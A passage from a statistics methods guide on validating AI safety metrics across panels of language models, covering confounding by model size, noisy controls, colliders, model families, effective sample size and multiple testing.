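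The researchers have the individual scores, so they could calculate the exact partial correlation for their panel. But it would still depend on a few models that depart from the general trend, such as Seed-OSS-36B, and noise would affect it more. The choice of test questions accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the HealthBench scores, but that is roughly a sixth of the 12% that remains after the adjustment.

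The width of the confidence interval depends on the partial correlation, the number of models and the number of controls, so it doesn't show how closely the metric follows model size. The correlation between the metric and the control is therefore worth reporting alongside any partial correlation. The better remedy is to add models that weaken that correlation, such as small models trained on a lot of text and large ones trained on little.

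### Noisy controls

Adjusting for a confounder only works fully if the researcher has measured it well. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which correlate only because both rise on hot days. In one simulated set of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a highly significant correlation of 0.33 remained. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious partial correlation in 92% of the runs.

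The ratings capture only part of the temperature, so adjusting for them removes only part of its effect. What remains is called *residual confounding*. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly conclude that a predictor adds something to the control, using a test that should make this mistake 5% of the time. In their table, the predictor and the control are equally reliable:

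| Sample size | True correlation of the confounder with each variable | Errors at reliability 0.4 | Errors at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

When adjustment removes only part of a confounder's effect, larger samples raise the false positive rate, just as they do without adjustment, because the test is more likely to detect the leftover correlation. In small panels, the false positive rate looks tolerable mainly because the test rarely detects anything.

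The confounding in a panel of language models can be stronger than in this table. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 with both the metric and the outcome, nothing else links the two, and the researcher controls for a proxy for capability with a reliability of 0.8. The expected partial correlation is 0.26 instead of zero. By the normal approximation, a test on sixteen models would give a false positive about 15% of the time, and a test on a hundred models about 74% of the time.

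Parameter count can be a noisy measure of capability. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge but only about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. The models must therefore differ in other ways that affect many subtasks, and a partial correlation that controls only for size does not account for those differences.

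One response, which Westfall and Yarkoni recommend when there is only one measurement of the confounder, is to repeat the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities. For RuDE on AdvancedIF, this means dividing both of size's correlations by the square root of the assumed reliability before using the formula. If size and the outcome correlate at 0.80, the results are:

| Assumed reliability of size as a measure of the true confounder | Partial correlation |
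|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.76 | about 0 |

If parameter count captures only about three quarters of the variance in whatever drives both scores, RuDE's advantage over scale disappears. That is not an extreme assumption, given how loosely size and ability are related in the two studies above. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the variation in parameter count is unrelated to either score, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

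### When the adjustment has the wrong shape

Partial correlation removes only the kind of relationship that the researcher fits between the control and each score. With ranked data, the researcher fits a straight line from the control's ranks to each score's ranks. If the control is model size and a score first falls and then rises with it, the line can miss the relationship completely.

Safety could plausibly have a U-shaped relationship with model size. A very small model fails to carry out a harmful request, a medium-sized one succeeds, and a large one recognises the request and refuses. Suppose seven models have size ranks from 1 to 7, and each model's metric and outcome both equal the squared distance of its size rank from 4. The scores are then 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. Size determines both scores but has zero correlation with either, so adjusting for it changes nothing, and the partial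 correlation between metric and outcome is 1.

Ranks also treat the step from 7 to 8 billion parameters the same as the step from 106 to 235 billion. This is harmless if the scores rise steadily with size, but it can distort the adjustment if most of the change happens in one part of the range.

The choice of how to adjust for a confounder can matter even with plenty of data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models to see whether differences in how they generate text predict how often they fail together. The partial rank correlation was −0.026 with a linear adjustment for capability, −0.110 with squared terms added, and −0.143 with the ranks of the capability scores. All three correlations are small, but the last is more than five times as large as the first.

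A squared term would solve the problem of the seven models, but it adds another control. An analysis of twelve models can include very few controls, and twelve points are too few to show which curve is right. Plotting both scores against size at least shows an obvious bend or a single model that determines the slope.

### Mediators and colliders

A partial correlation can also mislead when the researcher measures the control perfectly and models its relationships with the other variables correctly, because the formula contains no information about causes. Suppose a metric measures the quality of the pretraining data, and capability mediates the effect of data quality on the outcome, as in the data-filter example in the last section. Suppose also that capability correlates with the metric at 0.7 and with the outcome at 0.8. The metric and the outcome then correlate at 0.56, and controlling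 for capability reduces this to zero.

The three correlations would be exactly the same if capability were a confounder and data quality had no effect on safety. Improving the data would then not make the assistant safer, as it would in the earlier case. No calculation from the correlations can tell the two cases apart, so researchers need outside knowledge, such as which variables the developer fixed before training.

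A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect, and controlling for one can create a correlation that did not exist. Suppose a researcher controls for how highly people rate the instruct models in a public vote. Better base models get higher ratings, and models that refuse more requests get lower ones. If base-model quality correlates with the ratings at 0.6, refusals correlate with them at −0.5, and quality and refusals are unrelated, the partial correlation is

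(0 + 0.30)/√(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.43

This happens because, among models with the same rating, one that refuses a lot must have something else that raises its rating, which in this example is a better base model. A metric of base-model quality would then appear to predict refusals even though it does not.

Controls measured after post-training are the most likely to be colliders, because the behaviour under study may have affected them. Even a general-knowledge benchmark can be a collider if an overcautious model loses marks by refusing harmless questions. Scores from the base models avoid this problem, but they can still be mediators.

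### Parameters, compute or capability

Parameter count is the easiest control to obtain, but mixture-of-experts models have two counts: total parameters and active parameters, which are those used for each token. RuDE's HealthBench scores correlate at 0.94 with the total count and 0.85 with the active count. If each count correlated with the outcome at 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.01 controlling for total parameters and 0.17 controlling for active parameters. For AdvancedIF, the metric correlates at 0.80 with both counts, but the counts rank the models differently, so the partial correlations could still differ.

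Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so using it to measure scale can change how a result looks. For example, RuDE correctly favoured Qwen3-4B over Qwen2.5-7B, a pair that parameter count gets wrong. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion, so by the usual formula the two models took roughly 8.6 × 10²³ and 7.6 × 10²³ operations. Their compute is nearly equal, and the small difference favours the same model as RuDE. However, compute can't always be calculated, because developers do not always publish how much text they used.

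A capability composite, such as the combination of twelve benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, comes closest to measuring what larger models are better at, so it leaves less residual confounding. It is also the control most likely to be a mediator. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with MMLU but at 0.49 with GPQA. Suppose the R-Judge score correlated at 0.60 with some later outcome, and that outcome correlated at 0.70 with each of the two benchmarks. The partial correlation would be 0.20 controlling for MMLU and 0.41 controlling for GPQA.

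Researchers also cannot easily build a composite from a small panel. Wang and colleagues tried a principal component analysis on 18 models and five variables, but no component stood out from chance in a standard check. A composite made from a larger set of models is safer to use, as long as the models in the panel took the same tests.

The right control variable depends on the question. A team that will compare data filters while holding parameters and training tokens constant should adjust for both. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety metric measures anything other than general ability needs to control for a capability score instead. A dozen models are too few to include every candidate control in one analysis, but either can choose a main control in advance and report the results with the others separately, so that readers can see how much the results depend on that choice.

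### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Some confounders have no published measurement, such as the skill of a developer's post-training team. A *sensitivity analysis* turns the problem around and asks how closely such a variable would have to be related to both scores to explain the association. By the formula, the partial correlation falls to zero when

(correlation of confounder and metric) × (correlation of confounder and outcome) = observed correlation

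If size has already been taken into account, all three correlations must be the ones that remain after adjusting for size. For RuDE on AdvancedIF, with a partial correlation of 0.56, the hidden variable would need these strengths:

| Correlation with the metric | Correlation needed with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | impossible |

Only a strong confounder could remove the whole association by itself, and the developer is a plausible candidate. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of finished models, the developer accounted for between 34% and 57% of the capability-adjusted differences in safety, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.58 to 0.75. If the correlation here were at the upper end of that range, a correlation of 0.74 between the developer and the metric would be enough to remove the association. However, those figures come from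 other models and other outcomes, and nobody has measured how closely developer skill is related to RuDE scores at a given model size.

A much weaker hidden variable would remove the statistical significance. If the researchers could measure this variable and add it as a second control, a correlation of about 0.22 between it and each score would bring the partial correlation below the critical value for sixteen models. The evidence that the true value is above zero is therefore not robust to hidden confounding, although the estimate of 0.56 is fairly robust.

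### "Not significant, so it only measures scale"

A metric's strong correlation with the outcome may no longer be significant after adjusting for size, but in a small sample this does not show that the metric only measures scale. RuDE could be an example. If size and the AdvancedIF results correlate at 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.46, with a p-value of 0.09. The interval runs from −0.10 to 0.80, so the data fit a strong relationship at a given size about as well as they fit none.

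A partial correlation test would often miss a real relationship, because small panels of models have as little power with a control as without one. If the true partial correlation is 0.5, a test on twelve independent models gives a significant positive result only about 35% of the time, even with a perfectly measured control.

Suppose half of all candidate metrics have a true partial correlation of 0.5 and the other half measure only scale. In panels of twelve models, about 65% of the first group and 95% of the second would give a non-significant result. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that a metric measures only scale, since it raises the probability from 50% to 59%.

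A reliable answer would take many more models. Detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 33. For a partial correlation of 0.3, Westfall and Yarkoni estimate about 80 if the control is measured perfectly. With methods that properly account for noise in the control, they estimate about 180 at a reliability of 0.8 and about 1,200 at a reliability of 0.4, if the confounding is strong.

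Showing that a metric measures only scale requires an equivalence test like the one Gringras ran. With his limits of ±0.30 and one control, no metric could pass with fewer than 33 models. A researcher with twelve models who discards every metric that fails the significance test will lose about two thirds of those with a true partial correlation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, a metric with that correlation would put two models of the same size in the right order about 67% of the time.

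## Model families and the effective number of independent models

The formulas so far have treated every model as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose, however, that a developer filters its web data with unusual care, pretrains models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the result, and then post-trains all three with the same recipe. If the filter happens to raise the metric and the recipe happens to raise the outcome, all three models will score high on both because of a single coincidence, even though they look like three separate confirmations of the metric.

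The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike the members of a family are. It is the share of the variance in a score that lies between families. If the ICC is 0, two models from one family are no more alike than two models from different families, and if it is 1, all members of a family have the same score.

For an average, the cost of this similarity follows from the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

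where m is the number of observations in each group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had an ICC of 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. By the same formula, the average score of twelve models in four families of three, with an ICC of 0.6, is as uncertain as an average over 5.5 independent models.

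### Effective sample size for a correlation

A correlation loses less information than an average, because family resemblance produces chance correlations only if both scores have it. Suppose every model in a family has the same metric score, but their outcomes are unrelated. Each outcome is then a fresh draw, and the family is no more likely than unrelated models to line up by accident. The formula therefore uses the product of the two ICCs:

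effective n ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC of metric × ICC of outcome)

For twelve models in four families of three, with both ICCs at 0.6, the effective number of independent models is 12/(1 + 2 × 0.36), or about 7. The idea comes from Clifford, Richardson and Hémon, who in 1989 studied correlations between maps, where neighbouring districts tend to have similar values. They defined the effective sample size as the number of independent observations that would give a correlation with as much chance variation as the one between the maps.

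| ICC of metric | ICC of outcome | Effective number of models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

With seven models instead of twelve, the critical value for ρ rises from 0.587 to 0.786, and the 95% interval around an observed 0.70 widens from [0.14, 0.92] to [−0.22, 0.96]. A researcher who ignored the families and used the critical value for twelve would find a significant correlation for about 17% of uninformative metrics, rather than 5%.

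By the same formula, adding models from new developers in this example raises the effective number more than adding sizes to existing families. A fourth size in each of the four families raises it from 7 to 7.7, while adding four models from four new developers instead raises it to 10.4. The original four families could never count as more than about 11 independent models, however many sizes they contained.

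ICC estimates from small panels are imprecise. With four families of three models, an estimated ICC of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.96. The effective number of independent models would be about four if both scores had an ICC at the top of that range, and twelve if both were at the bottom.

The average RuDE scores of Li and colleagues' sixteen base models have an ICC of only about 0.3 across the seven series, because most of the larger series include both weak small models and strong large ones. The ICC of the outcomes is unknown. If the instruct models in each series all performed identically, the panel would be equivalent to about ten independent models, or about seven if Alibaba's two generations of Qwen count as one family. With ten, the interval around the correlation of 0.84 on AdvancedIF would run from 0.34 to 0.97, and the intervals for HealthBench and WritingBench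 would both include zero. Identical performance within each series is a pessimistic assumption, but the published intervals for individual scores do not rule it out.

### Twenty-one models, five families

The best example of a family problem comes from research on multilingual models. Holmström and colleagues studied which measurements on a base model predict *cross-lingual transfer*, the ability to learn a task from English examples and then do it in other languages. Cross-lingual transfer is not a safety outcome, but testing what predicts it has the same form as validating a safety metric.

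The panel has five sizes each of BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3, plus one SmolLM3 model, from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned every model themselves on five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, using only English training data. They then averaged its scores in up to nine other languages. They compared four metrics of how far a model uses the same internal representations for different languages:

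- **ILO** (interlingual local overlap) looks at the five nearest neighbours of each token's representation and measures how widely they are spread over other languages.
- **ANC** (average neuron-wise correlation) measures how similarly each neuron responds to the same sentence in two languages.
- **GMM dominance** fits a statistical model to each language's representations and counts the tokens that fit another language better than their own.
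- **CKA** (centered kernel alignment) compares the overall pattern of distances between sentences in two languages.

| Metric | ρ, all models | ρ, controlling for size | Within-family p | BLOOM | OPT | Qwen3 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.60 | −0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
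| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The last four columns give ρ within each family. ILO and ANC both look excellent by overall correlation, and controlling for the logarithm of parameter count hardly changes either, but the within-family test separates them. Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times, only among models of the same family, and recalculated the correlation across all 21 models each time. This preserves every difference between families and destroys only the order within them. The shuffled correlation was at least as high as the real one in 1.4% of shuffles for ILO and 40% for ANC, so the order of models within each family contributed little to ANC's correlation of 0.84.

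Controlling for size missed this because the families differ in ways that are mostly unrelated to size. OPT and Qwen3 span similar parameter counts, but Meta trained OPT on mostly English text and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and dialects. OPT therefore scores low on both sharing and transfer at every size. Parameter count cannot explain that difference, so a partial correlation does not remove it. The adjustment mainly removes variation within each family, where larger models usually transfer better.

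The overall correlation combines a correlation between families and one within them:

overall = √(ICC₁ × ICC₂) × between-family + √((1 − ICC₁)(1 − ICC₂)) × within-family

Calculated from the published scores, the ICC is about 0.85 for ILO and 0.84 for transfer. The between-family correlation then has a weight of 0.85 and the within-family correlation a weight of only 0.15. If ANC clusters as strongly as ILO, it could reach an overall correlation of about 0.84 by ranking the families perfectly and predicting nothing inside them. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and only a guide for ranks.)

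Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size between families is closer to five than to 21. The effective-sample-size formula, adjusted for the single SmolLM3 model, gives 5.7. The interval around ILO's correlation of 0.90 would run from 0.73 to 0.97 with 21 independent models, but from about 0.06 to 0.99 with 5.7. The correlations also depend heavily on OPT, the one family without deliberate multilingual training. Without OPT, the correlation falls to 0.78 for ILO and 0.64 for ANC, but rises to 0.66 for GMM dominance.

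### What the within-family test leaves in

Holmström and colleagues conclude that only ILO survives their controls for size, family and task. But they applied these controls one at a time, and the within-family test does not control for size. Size is the most obvious difference between models in the same family, so a metric that rises with size will pass the test whenever transfer also rises with size.

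The published scores suggest that this happened. The four larger families contain 40 pairs of models from the same family. Ranking by parameter count puts 38 of these pairs in the right order for transfer, and ranking by ILO puts 34 in the right order. The two rankings disagree on only four pairs, and parameter count is correct on all four. Each of those pairs includes the largest XGLM model, which has the lowest ILO score in its family but the best transfer. Within these families, there is no sign that ILO adds anything to parameter count.

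ILO may still be a good metric, because it also distinguishes models of similar size from different families. The models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters have these scores:

| Model | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM 7.5B | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.63 | 0.67 |

That pattern is promising, but it rests on four models. The evidence that ILO predicts more than size comes from comparisons among five families.

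ANC's failure is also less clear than its p-value of 0.40 suggests. Its correlation is high in three of the four families and strongly negative in XGLM. The test that gave this p-value used the correlation across all 21 models, which depends little on the order within each family. Another reasonable test averages the four within-family correlations, which gives 0.70 for ILO and 0.48 for ANC. Across all possible arrangements, the one-sided p-value for an average at least that high is 0.002 for ILO and 0.03 for ANC. Both metrics pass this test, but model size could still explain both results.

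### Tests that treat the family as the unit

The simplest way to deal with families is to average the metric and the outcome within each one and correlate the averages. A coincidence shared by a family's models is then counted only once. But twelve models in four families become four data points, too few for even a perfect ranking to be significant. In Holmström and colleagues' panel, ILO ranks the five family averages perfectly (p = 0.017). One of those families is a single model, SmolLM3, and without it the ranking is still perfect but no longer significant.

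*Sign-flipping* instead uses the relationship within each family. The researcher calculates a correlation or slope for each family and averages them. If the metric is uninformative, each family's result is as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher compares the average with the averages from every possible combination of signs. Four families have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/16, or 0.125. It takes six families to get below 0.05. For ILO, 2 of the 16 combinations give an average at least as high as the real one, so the one-sided p is 0.125, compared with 0.002 when individual models are shuffled.

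Shuffling models within families tests whether ILO and transfer are related in these four families. Sign-flipping treats the families as a sample and tests whether the relationship is positive in families generally, which remains uncertain because the relationship is flat in one of the four.

For four families of three, within-family shuffling has 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible arrangements, so its smallest p-values are far lower:

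| Method, four families of three | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Correlating family averages | 24 | 0.083 |
| Sign-flipping | 16 | 0.125 |
| Shuffling within families | 1,296 | 0.0015 |

A metric can pass the test in the last row because of model size alone. If both scores rise with size in every family and have no other connection, the real arrangement is still the best of the 1,296 and gives the lowest possible p-value. Researchers can instead shuffle what remains of the scores after adjusting for size, but in a family of three sizes very little remains.

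The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole families instead of individual models. *Who Gets Named* used it to resample entire prompts, which works well with 120 prompts. With four families, a resample contains only 2.7 different families on average, and one resample in 64 consists of a single family repeated four times. The resulting interval can look precise just because so few resamples are possible.

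Standard errors that allow for clustering tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and statisticians usually recommend a correction below about 30. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) grouped its data into 22 tasks and computed a p-value of 0.0002 with such standard errors. It then repeated the test with a *wild cluster bootstrap*, which randomly flips the signs of the errors for a whole task at a time, and got 0.0018. The result was still significant, but the same ninefold increase would have raised a p-value of 0.02 to 0.18. The bootstrap can draw from about four million sign patterns with 22 clusters, but only 16 with four.

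Leaving out one developer at a time, as Wang and colleagues did, shows whether the result depends on a single developer's models. Removing OPT from the multilingual panel is a partial version of this check. Like leaving out single models, the method gives no confidence interval. It also cannot show how a new developer's models would behave.

Clustering can also make comparisons more precise. In *Who Gets Named*, all four chatbots answered every prompt, so comparisons between chatbots on the same prompt were more precise than the design effect implied, because prompt-specific effects cancelled out. Comparing two base models from the same family similarly removes differences in tokenizer, architecture and most of the data, leaving the researcher to account for size.

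### Random effects for families

A *mixed model* combines information from within and between families. In its simplest form, each outcome is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the metric, a shift shared by the family (the *random intercept*), and an error for the individual model. The mixed model assumes that the families' shifts come from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. Adding a *random slope* lets the metric's effect differ between families.

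Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, used this approach to test whether larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between their accuracy in English and in other languages. They gave each family its own intercept and slope on parameter count, because families may improve with size at different rates. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the interval for the change in the gap included zero. The method suits their data, which cover 91 languages and thousands of questions, but the estimates for some families still depend on data from the others. Mistral, for example, contributes only one model, which isn't enough to estimate a slope.

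The number of families limits how well such a model can estimate the variation between them. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) found an accuracy gap of at least 60 percentage points in all six text-to-speech models it tested, but the six belong to only three families. The paper rejects one of its own confidence intervals as too narrow, because three families give little information about how much the gap varies between them. It also fitted the model with several *priors*, which are assumptions about that variation made before seeing the data. The widest prior gave a one-in-25 chance that a fourth family would have no gap or a reversed one. Few safety metrics will produce results as consistent as these six gaps.

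In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), adding the SmolLM2 family to a set of seven models raised the estimated variance between families from zero to 21.5% of the total. A reliability coefficient for generalising across families rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. The paper warns against taking the higher figure as progress. SmolLM2 is the only family whose models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the apparent difference between families is probably a difference in size.

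A random intercept also does not separate the correlation within families from the correlation between them. The estimated effect of the metric is a blend of the two, so if they differ, as ANC's may, the estimate describes neither. Researchers can add each family's average metric score as a second predictor, or estimate the two correlations separately, as linguists do.

### Lessons from language families

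Linguists have faced the same problem, which they call *Galton's problem*, for much longer. Languages resemble each other because of common ancestry and contact, so a correlation across languages may come from a few historical accidents. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) works through two examples with opposite outcomes.

Jäger examined the claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, treated as independent, the correlation is 0.39, with an interval far from zero. When Jäger estimated the correlation separately between and within language families, it was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. A direct effect of population on sounds should also appear within families, so Jäger attributes the overall pattern to a common cause related to geography and history. The analogous finding for a safety metric would be that careful developers'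 models score better at both stages, but the metric has no predictive value among models from the same developer.

The other example is the tendency of languages with prefixes to use prepositions and languages with suffixes to use postpositions. Treating 422 languages as independent gives a correlation of 0.79. The model with random effects for families gives correlations of 0.71 between families and 0.50 within them. The within-family interval runs from −0.67 to 0.98, so even with this many languages, the method could not determine whether the pattern holds within families.

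Jäger points out that the method treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek, because all three are Indo-European. It also assumes that the members of every family are equally alike, although the Mongolic languages separated 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic ones more than 10,000 years ago. Model families are uneven in the same ways. Two sizes of Qwen3 are presumably more alike than a Qwen3 and a Qwen2.5 model, and a developer may change its data much more between some generations than others.

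*Phylogenetic methods* replace the list of families with a tree whose branch lengths represent how much two lineages have diverged. Jäger used such a tree and found a within-family correlation of 0.35 between prefixes and prepositions (interval 0.07 to 0.62), so the relationship is probably real at both levels. The within-family correlation between population and sounds was −0.04, with an interval that included zero.

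The biologist Joseph Felsenstein introduced the best-known method of this kind in 1985. His *independent contrasts* compare branches instead of individual species. Suppose models A and B come from one lineage and C and D from another. The contrasts are A minus B, C minus D, and the average of A and B minus the average of C and D (weighted if the branches differ in length). Whatever A and B inherited from their common ancestor cancels out in A minus B. The researcher calculates each contrast for both the metric and the outcome, divides it by the spread expected from the branch lengths, and correlates the metric contrasts with the outcome contrasts.

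The method gets eleven contrasts from twelve models, rather than an effective sample of seven, by assuming that the tree is right and that the same relationship holds on every branch. Dividing by the expected spread also magnifies small differences between closely related models, including the part due to measurement noise.

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) showed how to build a family tree of language models without knowing how developers trained them. They gave each model the openings of passages of mathematics or code and sampled short continuations. They treated the openings as genes and the continuations as variants of those genes, then used a formula from population genetics to calculate how similar any two models are. About 128 openings with 32 samples each were enough for a reasonably stable result. The full analysis covered 111 open and 45 closed models. For five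 models descended from Mistral, the reconstructed tree branched the same way as the true one. When Yax and colleagues used distances based on these similarities to predict benchmark scores, they tested each prediction on a family they had left out when fitting the predictor, because scores within a family can be highly correlated.

A tree built from outputs measures resemblance, which may have causes other than descent. Two unrelated models with similar post-training could end up close together, and adjusting for that closeness might remove the behaviour that the metric should predict. Building the tree from the base models' outputs avoids part of this problem. Jäger's language tree has comparable flaws, such as splitting the Afro-Asiatic languages into seven groups, and Jäger treats it as a stand-in for expected similarity rather than as history. Different sizes in a model family usually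 do not descend from each other. Developers often pretrain each from scratch on much the same data, so the branches all start from the same point and the tree adds little to a family label. A tree is more useful for panels with many fine-tuned or further-trained versions of the same weights.

### How alike are the finished models?

The effective sample size depends on the outcomes as well as the metric, and post-training could make models with the same base behave very differently. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes relevant to AI welfare, such as shutdown or loss of memory, in five question formats. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes, share base weights and differ only in post-training. Their preference scores across the 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlations with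 models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and OpenAI were between 0.57 and 0.60.

This is weaker evidence for independence than it seems. Hermes gave a scorable answer to only 37.1% of the questions, and 32.4% of its responses broke off at the length limit. Its scores are therefore very noisy, and they did not correlate above 0.26 with those of any other model. Even without that problem, 15 outcomes give an interval from about −0.47 to 0.55 around a correlation of 0.05. Hung describes the result as consistent with preferences coming from post-training, but not as proof, and recommends repeating the comparison with a higher length limit.

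If the result held for safety outcomes, the effective sample size would be larger, but a base-model metric could predict less of the outcome. Such a metric gives the same score to two assistants built on the same base model, as with Meta's two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so it cannot predict any difference between them. If the base model accounts for a share s of the variance in the outcome, the metric's correlation with the outcome cannot exceed √s. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, which used one kind of post-training throughout, that share was 81%, so the ceiling was 0.90. If different post-training methods reduced the share to 25%, the ceiling would be 0.50. Hung's 0.05 is not an estimate of s, because it comes from comparing patterns across questions, not overall levels across models. Testing several differently trained versions of each of a dozen base models would give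 the right figure.

The highest correlation in Hung's data, 0.95, was between GLM and Kimi, which come from different developers. Part of that correlation reflects preferences that most of the models share, since every pair among the five models with nearly complete data correlated at 0.62 or more. Still, treating GLM and Kimi as unrelated families, as an analysis of RuDE's panel would, may count similar evidence twice.

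*Distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can make models from different companies related. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on answers from its R1 model. Each of these belongs to the Qwen or Llama family by its weights and to R1's family by its behaviour. Developers may also train on a competitor's answers without announcing it, so a panel can contain relationships that nobody outside the companies knows about.

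Models from different families can also share pretraining data. SmolLM3 and XGLM are separate families in Holmström and colleagues' panel, but both learned largely from text that originated in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Sharing matters mainly when it is uneven, because material common to every model moves all the scores together and creates no differences for a correlation to detect. If the four families in the earlier example form two pairs, each with its own source of synthetic data, and models from paired families correlate at 0.3 on both scores, the effective sample falls from 7 to about 6. If the synthetic data also improve both scores directly, their source is a confounder, and adjusting for family labels and parameter counts will not remove it.

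## Selecting metrics and adding models after seeing results

A p-value is only accurate if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Work on safety metrics rarely meets this condition. A team hoping to predict refusals from base models usually tries several metrics, scores each in several ways and reports the version that worked. Developers also keep releasing models, so the team has to decide which to add and when to stop.

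### Twenty metrics on twelve models

Suppose a team tries 20 metrics on 12 independent models, and none of the metrics has anything to do with the outcome or with the other metrics. Each has a 5% chance of passing a two-sided test, so the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The strongest of the 20 correlations, ignoring signs, will be at least 0.62 in about half of such searches.

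| Models | Critical ρ for one metric | Typical largest ρ among 20 useless metrics | ρ that at most 5% of such searches reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Real metrics are usually correlated with each other. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks. If 20 useless safety metrics were all correlated that strongly, the probability that at least one passes would fall to about 27%, but the average number of false positives would still be one per search. When any metric passed, an average of almost four would pass together. They would seem to confirm each other, although they would all reflect the same chance pattern in the same twelve models.

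Related models make the problem worse. In the last section's example of twelve models in four families, an uninformative metric passed the usual test about 17% of the time. With 20 such metrics that were independent of one another, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 98%.

### Choices within a single metric

A team with only one metric still has many choices. It can word the prompt in several ways and include zero, two or five worked examples. If the metric is computed from a model's activations, the team must also choose a layer, and a model may have dozens. It can test the metric against refusals of plain requests, resistance to jailbreaks or behaviour as an agent. Five prompts, four layers and three outcomes make 60 analyses. If the team can also leave out up to two of the twelve models, perhaps because their answers were hard to parse, it can run each analysis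 on 79 different sets of models.

The problem can arise even if nobody runs all of these analyses. A researcher who tries one layer, finds nothing and moves to the next will stop when something works. Each step may have a sensible justification, but the final p-value doesn't account for the steps the researcher would have taken if the results had been different.

The scoring rule alone can change the sign of a result. Wang and colleagues tested whether R-Judge, in which a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, predicts how well the same model avoids blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. They adjusted for capability and scored the R-Judge answers of the same 18 models in four ways:

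| R-Judge score | Adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|
| Specificity (share of safe records labelled safe) | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.19 |
| F1 (the benchmark's official score) | −0.29 |
| Recall (share of unsafe records labelled unsafe) | −0.46 |

None of the four results is significant. A paper that reported only the top row would present a promising predictor, whereas the bottom row alone would suggest that models that are better at recognizing danger are less safe.

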